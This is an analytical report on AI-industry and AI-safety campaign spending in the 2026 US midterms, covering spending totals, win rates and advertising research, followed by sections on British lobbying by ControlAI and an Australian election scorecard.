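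Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, made the industry's case by buying at least $2.54 million of television advertisements in Ohio between 7 September and 21 October, according to a DeSmog analysis that Truthdig published. The ads claimed that data centres had created more than 95,000 jobs in the state, and did not endorse either candidate. The nonprofit also advertised in Wisconsin and Kansas, where Tomorrow Together had targets. The election results suggest that it failed to persuade voters in any of the three states.

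In exit polls, 55 percent of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and those voters were more likely to choose Democrats, according to the Cato Institute. Some of them had surely been planning to vote for Brown anyway and had picked up the issue from his advertisements. It is reasonable to conclude that the issue of data centres helped Brown, but the polling does not show that the populist super PACs did.

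### Testing the claim of eleven wins out of eleven

Gage credits the populists with defeating all eleven of their targets, six for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance. Husted is on both lists, so the total is ten candidates.

| Candidate | Race | Opposed by | Announced spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Husted (R) | Ohio, Senate | Both | Part of Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million |
| Roger Marshall (R) | Kansas, Senate | Tomorrow Together | Part of the same $2.5 million |
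| Juan Ciscomani (R) | Arizona 6th | Tomorrow Together | Part of $4 million |
| Tom Barrett (R) | Michigan 7th | Tomorrow Together | Part of the same $4 million |
| Derrick Van Orden (R) | Wisconsin 3rd | Tomorrow Together | Part of the same $4 million |
| Rob Bresnahan (R) | Pennsylvania 8th | Tomorrow Together | Part of the same $4 million |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Guardrails Alliance | Part of $1.2 million |
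| Jay Feely (R) | Arizona 1st | Guardrails Alliance | Part of the same $1.2 million |
| Jimmy Gomez (D) | California 34th | Guardrails Alliance | Part of the same $1.2 million |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | Not in the October announcement |

Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The groups picked Republicans in competitive districts, who are the most likely to lose in a bad year for their party. Suppose each had a 90 percent chance of losing without the populists' involvement. Then all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time, and if Gomez had an even chance, the groups would have a perfect record about one time in five. The true figure is probably higher, because a national swing affects all the races together.

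*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) criticised the industry's super PACs for going undefeated in races they were always going to win. A group can build a similarly impressive record by attacking vulnerable incumbents in a wave year.

Marshall's defeat looks like the best evidence for the populists, because Kansas had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932. But Republicans also lost the Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by a wider margin than Kansas. Neither populist group targeted that seat, so the super PACs' advertisements can't have mattered there. The Democrat in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", so the issue may have helped Democrats in both states.

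Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Alexandra Mealer, Rhett Marques and Scott Singer had money from Public First, a network that wants stricter AI rules, and also lost. Republicans in competitive districts seem to have lost whether AI money was spent for or against them.

The attacks may still have won votes. Several of the Democrats who beat Tomorrow Together's targets, including Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and Will Lawrence in Michigan, had also campaigned against data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. Measuring what the super PACs added would require comparing the swing in the districts they attacked with the swing in similar districts they left alone. Better still, a group could list twenty vulnerable opponents and attack ten chosen at random. Political donors seldom agree to this, because it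 means not spending in some races they care about.

### Catastrophe, jobs and electricity bills

The populists and the safety movement both want rules for AI, but for different reasons. Gage summarises the populists' view as "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology". Many people in the safety movement believe the problem is mostly the technology itself, because a sufficiently capable model could get out of control or help someone build a biological weapon even if a well-meaning public agency owned it.

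The two sides would therefore count different things as success. A law that made data centres pay for their own electricity would help a family with rising bills but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A local ban might also do nothing to prevent one if the company builds elsewhere, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. The safety movement has reason to worry that politicians will address the popular complaints and then consider AI to be regulated.

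The populists can answer that campaigning on audits of frontier models would never have won an election. Ynet attributes the pro-regulation side's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into concrete worries about jobs, children and data centres. A more fundamental argument for tackling corporate power first is that if a handful of companies can defeat any legislator who crosses them, safety laws will fail too.

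Voters may not see much of a conflict. In the Guardrails Action poll, about three in five people in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, including most Republicans. Agreeing with a pollster requires no commitment, but the result suggests that safety groups could talk about catastrophe more openly than they have.

A federal bill could turn the difference into a dispute. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June would have made the largest developers hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far and reported that safety advocates were divided over whether to accept the trade. Someone who cares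 mainly about jobs and children would have less reason to accept it. On jobs, the draft offered research on the labour market, and its preemption clause might have cancelled some state child safety laws.

### Money from AI companies

Public First accepted $40 million from Anthropic, which restricted how the money could be used. Supporters of that decision argue that few other people are both rich enough and worried enough to compete with Leading the Future. The populists answer that voters who distrust AI companies will not make an exception for Anthropic. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit, similarly describes both big networks as "unabashed promoters of AI".

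If Guardrails Alliance makes AI money a political liability, Public First's support will also hurt the candidates who receive it. But so far, none of the populists' November targets is on Gage's list of candidates with Public First's support.

Guardrails Alliance campaigns against AI industry money but takes money from people whose salaries and stock come from AI companies. It can reasonably distinguish between a company seeking a favourable law and an employee protesting against their employer. But that distinction is weaker for a senior researcher with a large shareholding, and the group would have to explain it to voters it has taught to be suspicious of industry money.

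### Whether to work with Republicans

When Public First began, its Republican co-founder, Chris Stewart, said that AI oversight "isn't a partisan issue" (Mishler, 2025, *Former Lawmakers Launch PACs to Push AI Safeguards*). Public First also needs Republican votes to pass a federal law. Tomorrow Together, by contrast, treats AI as an advantage for the Democrats. Flaherty said that voters had not known which party to trust at the start of the campaign and that Democrats now had the lead. Guardrails Alliance is closer to his position than its attack on Gomez suggests. According to Holzman, it sent advice on AI and data centres to every Democratic office in Congress after the elections. It apparently sent none to Republican offices.

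The populists argue that politicians respond to the fear of losing, and Husted's conduct partly supports this. He proposed a bill to encourage states to make data centres pay for their own power after Brown's advertisements began. Senate Republicans advanced a similar measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act, but American Journal News reports that it would require state regulators only to hold hearings and consider new standards. Democrats called it toothless. Pressure from the other party may therefore produce a bill that appears responsive but changes little.

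A partisan threat is weaker because it gives Republicans no way to escape it. A Republican in a competitive seat who voted for strict AI rules could hardly expect a Democratic super PAC to help him keep the seat, or even to leave him alone. Public First can at least offer him support, but the Republicans it helped in competitive races lost in 2026, so by November that support did not look very valuable.

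### Where the two sides have cooperated

The populists and the safety groups have mostly cooperated against the same opponents. In New York, both opposed Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, although Guardrails Alliance got involved only days before the vote. According to Ynet, the wider coalition included consumer advocates, antitrust groups and AI engineers. Ynet names Brad Carson of Public First as a leader, along with Jay Shooster, a lawyer who recruited donors in Silicon Valley, and the Democratic strategist Rishi Bharwani.

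Their views on the risks may also be getting closer. On 13 November Tomorrow Together announced research into how to talk to voters about AI, with $1.1 million in initial funding. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, told the Associated Press that there might be "more and worse AI incidents in the next year" and that the group wanted to be ready to act.

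## The November 2026 results and what the spending can be shown to have done

Both AI networks claimed success after the elections of 3 November 2026. Public First had backed 17 candidates for Congress, and ten won. Leading the Future had backed 48, and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published Bloomberg's count. Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it lost its most expensive general-election race, in which it backed Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina.

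### Why the totals disagree

According to Bloomberg, the safety network Public First put more than $63 million into the elections, by its own account, and the industry network Leading the Future put in at least $54 million. FEC filings suggest instead that the industry network spent more. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $37.3 million of independent expenditures by that network's super PACs in 50 races up to 22 November. A month earlier, Citation Needed had recorded $23.3 million by Public First's super PACs in 14 races.

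Several counts based on the filings are consistent with each other. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. UA.News reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million of this, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First, the same sum that Citation Needed recorded. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan, for a total of roughly $37.4 million.

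Gage's figure of $27.9 million for all accelerationist committees is lower than the $37.3 million figure for Leading the Future alone. It is close to what Leading the Future spent on primaries, so it may leave out most of the network's autumn spending. Gage's $44.4 million for the other side covers the populists as well as the safety groups. If the $37.3 million figure is right, the combined lead of those two camps shrinks from $16.5 million to about $7 million. Each tracker also covers only selected committees. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a curated set with known ties to the AI industry, and a new committee can spend a good deal before anyone adds it.

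| Amount | What it counts | Up to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $63 million | Public First's own figure for the midterms | Early November | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, basis not stated | Early November | NDTV Profit |
| $37.3 million | Leading the Future network, for and against federal candidates | 22 November | Citation Needed |
| $23.3 million | Public First network, for and against federal candidates | 22 October | Citation Needed |
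| $44.4 million | All safety and populist committees | 6 November | Gage |
| $27.9 million | All accelerationist committees | 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | 5 November | Stan |

Bloomberg's figure of "at least $54 million" for Leading the Future probably covers everything its super PACs paid out, including salaries and transfers to the network's nonprofit. The lead super PAC had raised $75.1 million, and Stan reports that the network finished with just over $20 million. The difference is a little under $55 million, close to Bloomberg's figure.

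Public First's $63 million is harder to check. Besides the $23.3 million in the filings, reporters have identified about $7 million of advertisements for Republicans, $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener and $2 million for Latino Victory Fund. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, adds $500,000 that the nonprofit gave to Abundant Future, a super PAC that attacked one of Wiener's opponents. Together these come to about $36 million. Outsiders have only the group's own statement as evidence for the remaining $27 million. The super PACs' last two weeks of spending would account for some of it, and issue advertising could account for the rest.

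The super PACs' next FEC reports are due on 3 December and cover the period through 23 November. They should show how much the super PACs spent, but they will not settle Public First's claim, because the nonprofit does not have to report most of its issue advertising to the FEC.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future won at least 85 percent of its races, and Public First won 59 percent. A network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway, and Bloomberg notes that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

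Suppose that 40 of the network's 48 candidates ran in seats where their party's nominee wins 97 percent of the time, and that the other eight were in even contests. These numbers are invented but plausible. On average, the 40 safe candidates would win 38.8 seats and the other eight would win four, so the network could expect about 43 wins even if its advertisements had no effect. If the races were independent, the total would fall between 41 and 45 more than four times in five.

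In the same example, even extremely effective spending would barely change the win rate. If the money raised the chance of winning each of the eight close races from 50 to 75 percent, the expected number of wins would rise from about 43 to about 45, a difference too small to distinguish from good luck.

Public First could have made its own record look much better in the same way. Adding 20 candidates who each had a 97 percent chance of winning would have raised its expected win rate from 59 percent to about 79 percent without changing the country's AI policy.

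A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White sorted the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to supporting candidates who lost.

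White's similar tally of the general election is less useful for judging the AI networks because it combines AI and cryptocurrency money. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that, by the morning after the vote, the side backed by that money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result. Most of the money in those races came from the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone.

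Primary wins also do not show that the spending changed the results. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and its only loss was Alex Bores. But some of the winners did not need the help. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $1.26 million on Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann in Texas, where a candidate needs more than half the vote to avoid a runoff. Both won outright, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that their races "were never close".

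A fairer score would add up each candidate's chances of winning just before the network announced its support and compare the total with the number of wins. Prediction markets now make this possible for many races. The comparison would still mislead in a year like 2026, when Republicans did worse than expected almost everywhere, unless it also adjusted for the national swing.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

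Leading the Future supported Graham in her primary runoff and again in the autumn. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that on 16 September the network announced a $2 million campaign for Republican Senate candidates in states including South Carolina, Louisiana and Mississippi. In mid-October, a new super PAC in the network, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who supported data centres. According to Citation Needed, the whole network spent $5.2 million on Graham, a seventh of its spending on federal candidates. Earlier reports gave $4.1 million or $4.8 million, probably because they used earlier filings or left out the runoff.

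She won 46.5 percent of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years before.

Graham's loss does not prove that AI money is useless or harmful, though many readers took it that way. Miller and colleagues describe the network spending heavily on the race as the seat came to look at risk, and Graham might have lost by more without the money. A group that tries to rescue struggling candidates will often lose even if its advertisements help, while one that backs safe candidates will often win regardless.

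Carson argued that Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". Andrews attacked Graham over data centres, but Andrews also campaigned for phone-free schools and for protecting children online, and Democrats took Senate seats in other states that night, from Texas to Maine. One could test Carson's claim by comparing the swing against Graham with the swing against Republican senators in similar states who had no such backing. If she did no worse than they did, the data centres probably made little difference.

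### What research on advertising suggests

Political scientists have studied campaign advertising much more carefully than anyone has yet studied the AI networks. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a random group of voters and leaves a comparable group alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote or say they will vote. The average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

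Kalla and Broockman found some exceptions. Contact long before an election changed people's minds for a while, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns could also persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow the party label. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, so they are less informative about television.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements during the 2016 presidential campaign, in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, 2020). Participants watched either political advertisements or an unrelated commercial and then answered questions. On average, an advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7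 percentage points, though the second effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Effects were about as small in the primaries as in the general election.

Actual election results are somewhat more encouraging for campaigns. John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied races from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president to state treasurer. One of their methods compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market's border, where similar people see different numbers of advertisements. Advertising won votes at every level, mainly by persuading people rather than by turning out a party's own supporters. Its effects were much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races.

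These findings are consistent with each other if advertising works best on people who know little about the candidates, as many voters in House primaries do. A super PAC should therefore get the most for its money by supporting a little-known candidate in a primary, and the least by supporting a famous one in November.

None of the three studies tested a multimillion-dollar super PAC campaign in a House primary, though. Coppock and colleagues' result for primaries is a reason for caution, but it is a poor guide to a race between two county politicians because their advertisements were about presidential candidates, whom most Americans already had opinions about.

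Even a small effect from advertising could matter in a close race. Valerie Foushee won the primary in North Carolina's 4th district by 1,171 votes out of about 125,700. If advertisements persuaded 0.7 percent of voters to choose her over Nida Allam, about 880 people switched and her margin improved by about 1,760 votes, so she would have lost without them. The same shift would have closed only a third of Bores's losing margin in New York. The 0.7 percent figure is an uncertain estimate from a presidential race, and the calculation assumes that every voter saw the advertisements and leaves out advertising for Allam. It therefore doesn't show that the money elected Foushee.

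In this light, the networks' budgets look fairly sensible. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to UA.News's summary of a TechCrunch report, Leading the Future said that money in primaries does more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy. Observers Sledge interviewed gave a less flattering explanation. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and had retreated when they found out.

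The two explanations are compatible, and there may be a third. A network that wants friends in both parties makes enemies if it helps a Republican in a seat that could decide control of the House, but not if it supports a primary winner in a safe seat.

Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, but only 31 percent of it went to races that forecasters considered competitive, according to HR NEWS (2026). The research gives no reason to think that the rest could change a result. Spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to earn the gratitude of candidates who would soon vote on AI laws.

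### How much AI mattered to voters

In exit polls, 56 percent of American voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decisions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Campaigners for regulation cited such results as evidence that AI had become a voting issue. Representative Greg Casar called the elections an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

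The 56 percent is hard to interpret because a voter can call many things a major factor. Someone who voted mainly about prices could truthfully call prices, abortion, Trump and AI all major factors. To know where AI ranked, we would need the shares for other issues on the same question. The question also combines AI with data centres, so a farmer who dislikes the data centre next door is counted together with a programmer who fears human extinction. Candidates had spent months telling people that data centres mattered, and some voters will have repeated what they heard.

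AI ranks much lower in polls that compare issues. It came 29th of 39 in the Blue Rose Research survey. HR NEWS also wrote, days before the election, that voters were wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes.

Both kinds of poll can be right. Most voters seem to have disliked what they knew about AI and to have held it against candidates who seemed too friendly to the industry, but to have cared more about other issues. This makes AI a useful line of attack in close races, but it doesn't show that AI decided many of them. A candidate who campaigned only on AI safety would be taking a serious risk.

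The direction of public opinion may matter more to members of Congress than its strength, because few of them gain anything by defending an unpopular industry. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members would fear angering voters over AI far more than they feared the industry's money. His group wants that to be true, but the result in South Carolina probably made it more believable.

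### Whether the money frightened legislators

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers out of taking any risks on AI safety or regulating technology companies, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. As with Fairshake, such an effect would barely show up in election results or spending reports.

Several signs suggest that it failed. In July, Carson told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills and more discussion of them in Congress, which he attributed partly to worries about powerful new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Axios described candidates who wanted safety rules as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. By autumn, hundreds of Democratic advertisements were attacking data centres or large technology companies, which suggests that the party was not frightened.

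But attacking a data centre in an advertisement is much easier than writing a law about testing AI models. A member could run that advertisement and still agree to weaken a bill's clause on companies' liability to avoid opposition in the next primary, without anyone outside the office knowing. The spending could therefore have failed to deter public criticism and still have influenced the details of bills, which matter more to the companies.

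A researcher could test whether fear of the super PACs kept legislators from writing AI bills by comparing those who face a competitive primary with similar ones who don't. If it did, the first group's bills should have become fewer or weaker relative to the second group's after Leading the Future was founded in August 2025. State legislatures write enough AI bills to make the comparison possible, and many of their members hope to run for Congress.

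Any fear of Leading the Future has probably diminished. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' belief that it could end their careers. Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate undermined that belief, and Leading the Future's reputation had depended on Fairshake's. Some people on the industry's side had also lost confidence. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that month that he would not give again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

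### Access, and candidates who went their own way

Forty-one newly elected or re-elected members of Congress have a reason to listen to Leading the Future. After the election, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at how it might use this when he pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Safe seats suit a strategy of blocking or weakening bills because their members can stay in Congress for decades and come to lead committees.

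Some of the recipients already had influence over AI policy. In May, American Mission reported spending $260,000 to support Jay Obernolte, the Republican who circulated a draft federal AI law with Lori Trahan the next month. Leading the Future had also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, and Public First had bought advertisements for him. The money may not have influenced either man. The network probably supported Obernolte because of his views, and Gottheimer had support from groups that wanted different things.

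The candidates' later statements suggest that support secures less loyalty than donors might hope. In the clearest case, Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida with support from both networks, ended up supporting state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Donalds had already favoured state protections for children, so he may have accepted help from both sides without changing his position, although Public First could claim to have won the competition.

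Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat on whom the network spent $1.1 million, said after the election that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids", and asked for federal guardrails. Such guardrails are compatible with the single national law that Leading the Future wants, but his warning does not suggest that he will be a reliable ally. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom the network supported with nearly $600,000, stayed closer to its position and stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

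On the safety side, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Public First hoped its candidates would do this sort of unglamorous work. But the bill is weak evidence of the money's influence, because someone who cares enough to write it might have done so anyway.

Votes on preemption would be better evidence than statements. If members whom Leading the Future supported vote to override state laws more often than colleagues of the same party from similar districts, the money might be one reason. But the difference could also arise because the network chose candidates who already agreed with it. Members like Donalds and McAdams, whose views were uncertain when the money arrived, would therefore be the most informative.

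### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 elections, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates the AI industry supports. Leading the Future starts with about $20 million but without the second $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman had planned to give. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz supplied two-thirds of the $75.1 million its lead super PAC raised, so the network's future depends heavily on whether they want to keep giving.

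In July, Carson told CNBC that Public First would spend in 50 to 60 races in 2026, about three times the number of congressional candidates it ended up backing. The network now wants to make AI a leading issue in the presidential race, and Carson may run for president himself. McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* cites two people familiar with his plans who considered a run likely, though one stressed that he had not made a final decision and called it a "keyhole shot".

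Donors connected to the AI safety movement, many of them effective altruists, have been urging him to run. They expect AI to dominate the 2028 election and want a candidate who has worked on it for years. According to McHugh, some people in this community fear that AI could kill or enslave humanity before November 2028, so they have little reason to save their money for a later election.

Carson would begin as an obscure candidate. He left Congress in 2005 and has not worked in government since 2016. Advertising could make him better known, but Sides and colleagues found that advertising has the smallest effect in presidential races. Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon also showed that voters can learn a candidate's name from television and still choose someone else.

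Contribution limits would restrict how much Carson's wealthy donors could help his campaign. McHugh reports that AI safety advocates like to say they are "not capital constrained", but at the 2026 limit of $3,500 per person per election, raising $50 million for the primaries would take more than 14,000 donors. A super PAC could spend without limit to support him, but federal law bars candidates from using a committee they set up or control to raise unlimited sums, so Carson would have to leave Public First. Even then, his opponents would probably complain to the FEC if Public First advertised for him.

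Carson would also have to explain the $40 million from Anthropic. The restriction on the gift is a good legal answer, but Politico's polling found that Americans don't distinguish much between Anthropic and other AI companies. More Americans think Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a Republican than a Democrat. In a Democratic primary, Carson's rivals could bring up the gift along with the millions his network spent to elect Republicans.

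## Britain and Australia: seeking influence without super PACs

AI safety groups in Britain and Australia have no equivalent of the American super PACs. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligent AI, lobbies sitting politicians. Australians for AI Safety, a coalition of experts and campaigners, published an election scorecard in 2025 showing where parties and candidates stood on two AI policies.

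### The limits on campaign spending

A super PAC would be much less useful in Britain. The law bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and caps what outside groups may spend on other campaigning before a general election. Bates Wells' *New spending limits for non-party campaigners* explains that the limits usually apply for 365 days before the vote. A group must register with the Electoral Commission before spending more than £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transparency & donations*. Most foreign organisations may not spend more than £700.

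The government nearly doubled the spending caps in late 2023. At the 2024 election, a registered group could spend about £587,000 in England and about £762,000 across the United Kingdom. Many spent far less. The Electoral Commission's *First round of general election spending published* (2025) reports that the 18 registered groups that each spent £250,000 or less had a combined total of £1.14 million. Jobs and Democracy spent about the same amount as those 18 groups combined in ten days on Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina.

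Australia had no cap on spending by outside groups at its 2025 election, although a group that spent more than A$16,900 on campaigning had to report it. Parliament passed an Electoral Reform Act that February that limits such groups to about A$11 million nationally, but it came too late to apply to the election.

These spending caps do not restrict private meetings with politicians. ControlAI began its campaign after the 2024 election, and Britain does not have to hold another until 2029, so the caps have hardly affected the group.

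### How ControlAI recruits politicians

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started approaching members in late 2024. About three of its staff do this work full time. They ask politicians for meetings, explain why some experts think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a statement. Later they encourage signatories to speak publicly and propose legislation.

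Signatories note that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They agree that specialised AI helps science and public services but that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

That request is milder than ControlAI's own aim, because signing doesn't commit anyone to a ban. A Labour MP could also sign without contradicting the party, since Labour made the promise.

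Much of what is known about the results comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, posted by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its two authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this, but their enthusiasm needs some discounting. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" at the end of July, so recruitment may have slowed, unless the magazine was using an old count.

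The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including these three.

| Campaign | Aim | Supporters | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 politicians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3 to 5 |
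| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI recruited politicians quickly for a group with few staff and an unfamiliar subject. But only about 46 of them were MPs, and the People's Pledge recruited nearly twice as many MPs in less time. The People's Pledge had big advantages, including well-connected leaders and a public that already wanted a referendum. The post also claims that ControlAI signed up 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, but the figure appears to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. The 93 signatories who sat in Westminster would be about 6.6 percent of its members.

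Around half of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. This figure may overstate how persuasive the meetings were, because a politician who agrees to meet a group about human extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores the email. A fairer test would be to approach politicians in random order and compare the first group with those still waiting.

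### What Parliament has done

ControlAI's supporters have put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda. The House of Lords debated it twice in January 2026. In the first debate, a peer urged ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prevent anyone from developing it in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, another speaker recalled the 14-day limit on human embryo research (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A British committee had proposed that limit well before the science made it necessary, and it became an international standard.

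In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's part in the proposal. The government later rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

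Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the ban would cover AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, circumvent or neutralise the human authorities. The government would also have to monitor and restrict "precursors", which are resources that could help build such a system. Defining superintelligence by a system's abilities rather than its size avoids an arbitrary threshold, but regulators would have to judge those abilities before anyone had seen them used.

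Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that ControlAI published the letter. The letter is better evidence of commitment than the statement, because its signatories asked for an actual ban.

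The government refused to back the bill, and a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government might still consider narrower measures on national security.

The second reading of Sobel's bill, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate led by Lake, a Welsh MP who supports ControlAI. If the headline was right that this was the first, the Commons probably did not debate Sobel's bill on the 13th.

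### Whether the government has moved

In the autumn, ministers argued that Britain did not need an AI law. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to train the largest language models there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Companies that train on copyrighted work without permission risk being sued by the owners, but they can go ahead if they license their data. Copyright law also does not address whether the finished model is dangerous.

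Burnham sounded much more worried on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come a lot closer. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he would seek international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

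Burnham's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, is close to the idea behind Sobel's bill, which would ban systems that can escape their control. But Burnham has not endorsed a ban, and the compact depends on other countries agreeing to it, while the bill would make the principle law in Britain.

The timing is consistent with ControlAI having influenced Burnham. The September letter asked him to use the G20 presidency, and within weeks he promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office. But other events could easily explain the change. AI agents had broken into real organisations over the summer, and in late November a cyberattack using AI tools had forced Britain's benefits department to take services offline. Downing Street attributed Burnham's view of the danger to his conversations with the government's AI Security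 Institute and the heads of AI laboratories.

There is good evidence that ControlAI can get politicians to sign statements and some evidence that it can get them to propose laws, but no good evidence yet that it has changed what the government does.

### The Australian scorecard

Australians for AI Safety wanted the next government to establish an AI safety institute and pass an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems. The nonprofit Good Ancestors coordinated the effort, according to the forum post *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. Experts signed an open letter making both requests. Voters could look up where parties and local candidates stood, and could use the campaign's website to contact candidates who had not answered.

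The coalition argued that the public already agreed with it. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* cites a 2024 survey in which nine in ten Australians supported a new government body to regulate AI. As with the American polls, this support does not mean that AI decides how people vote.

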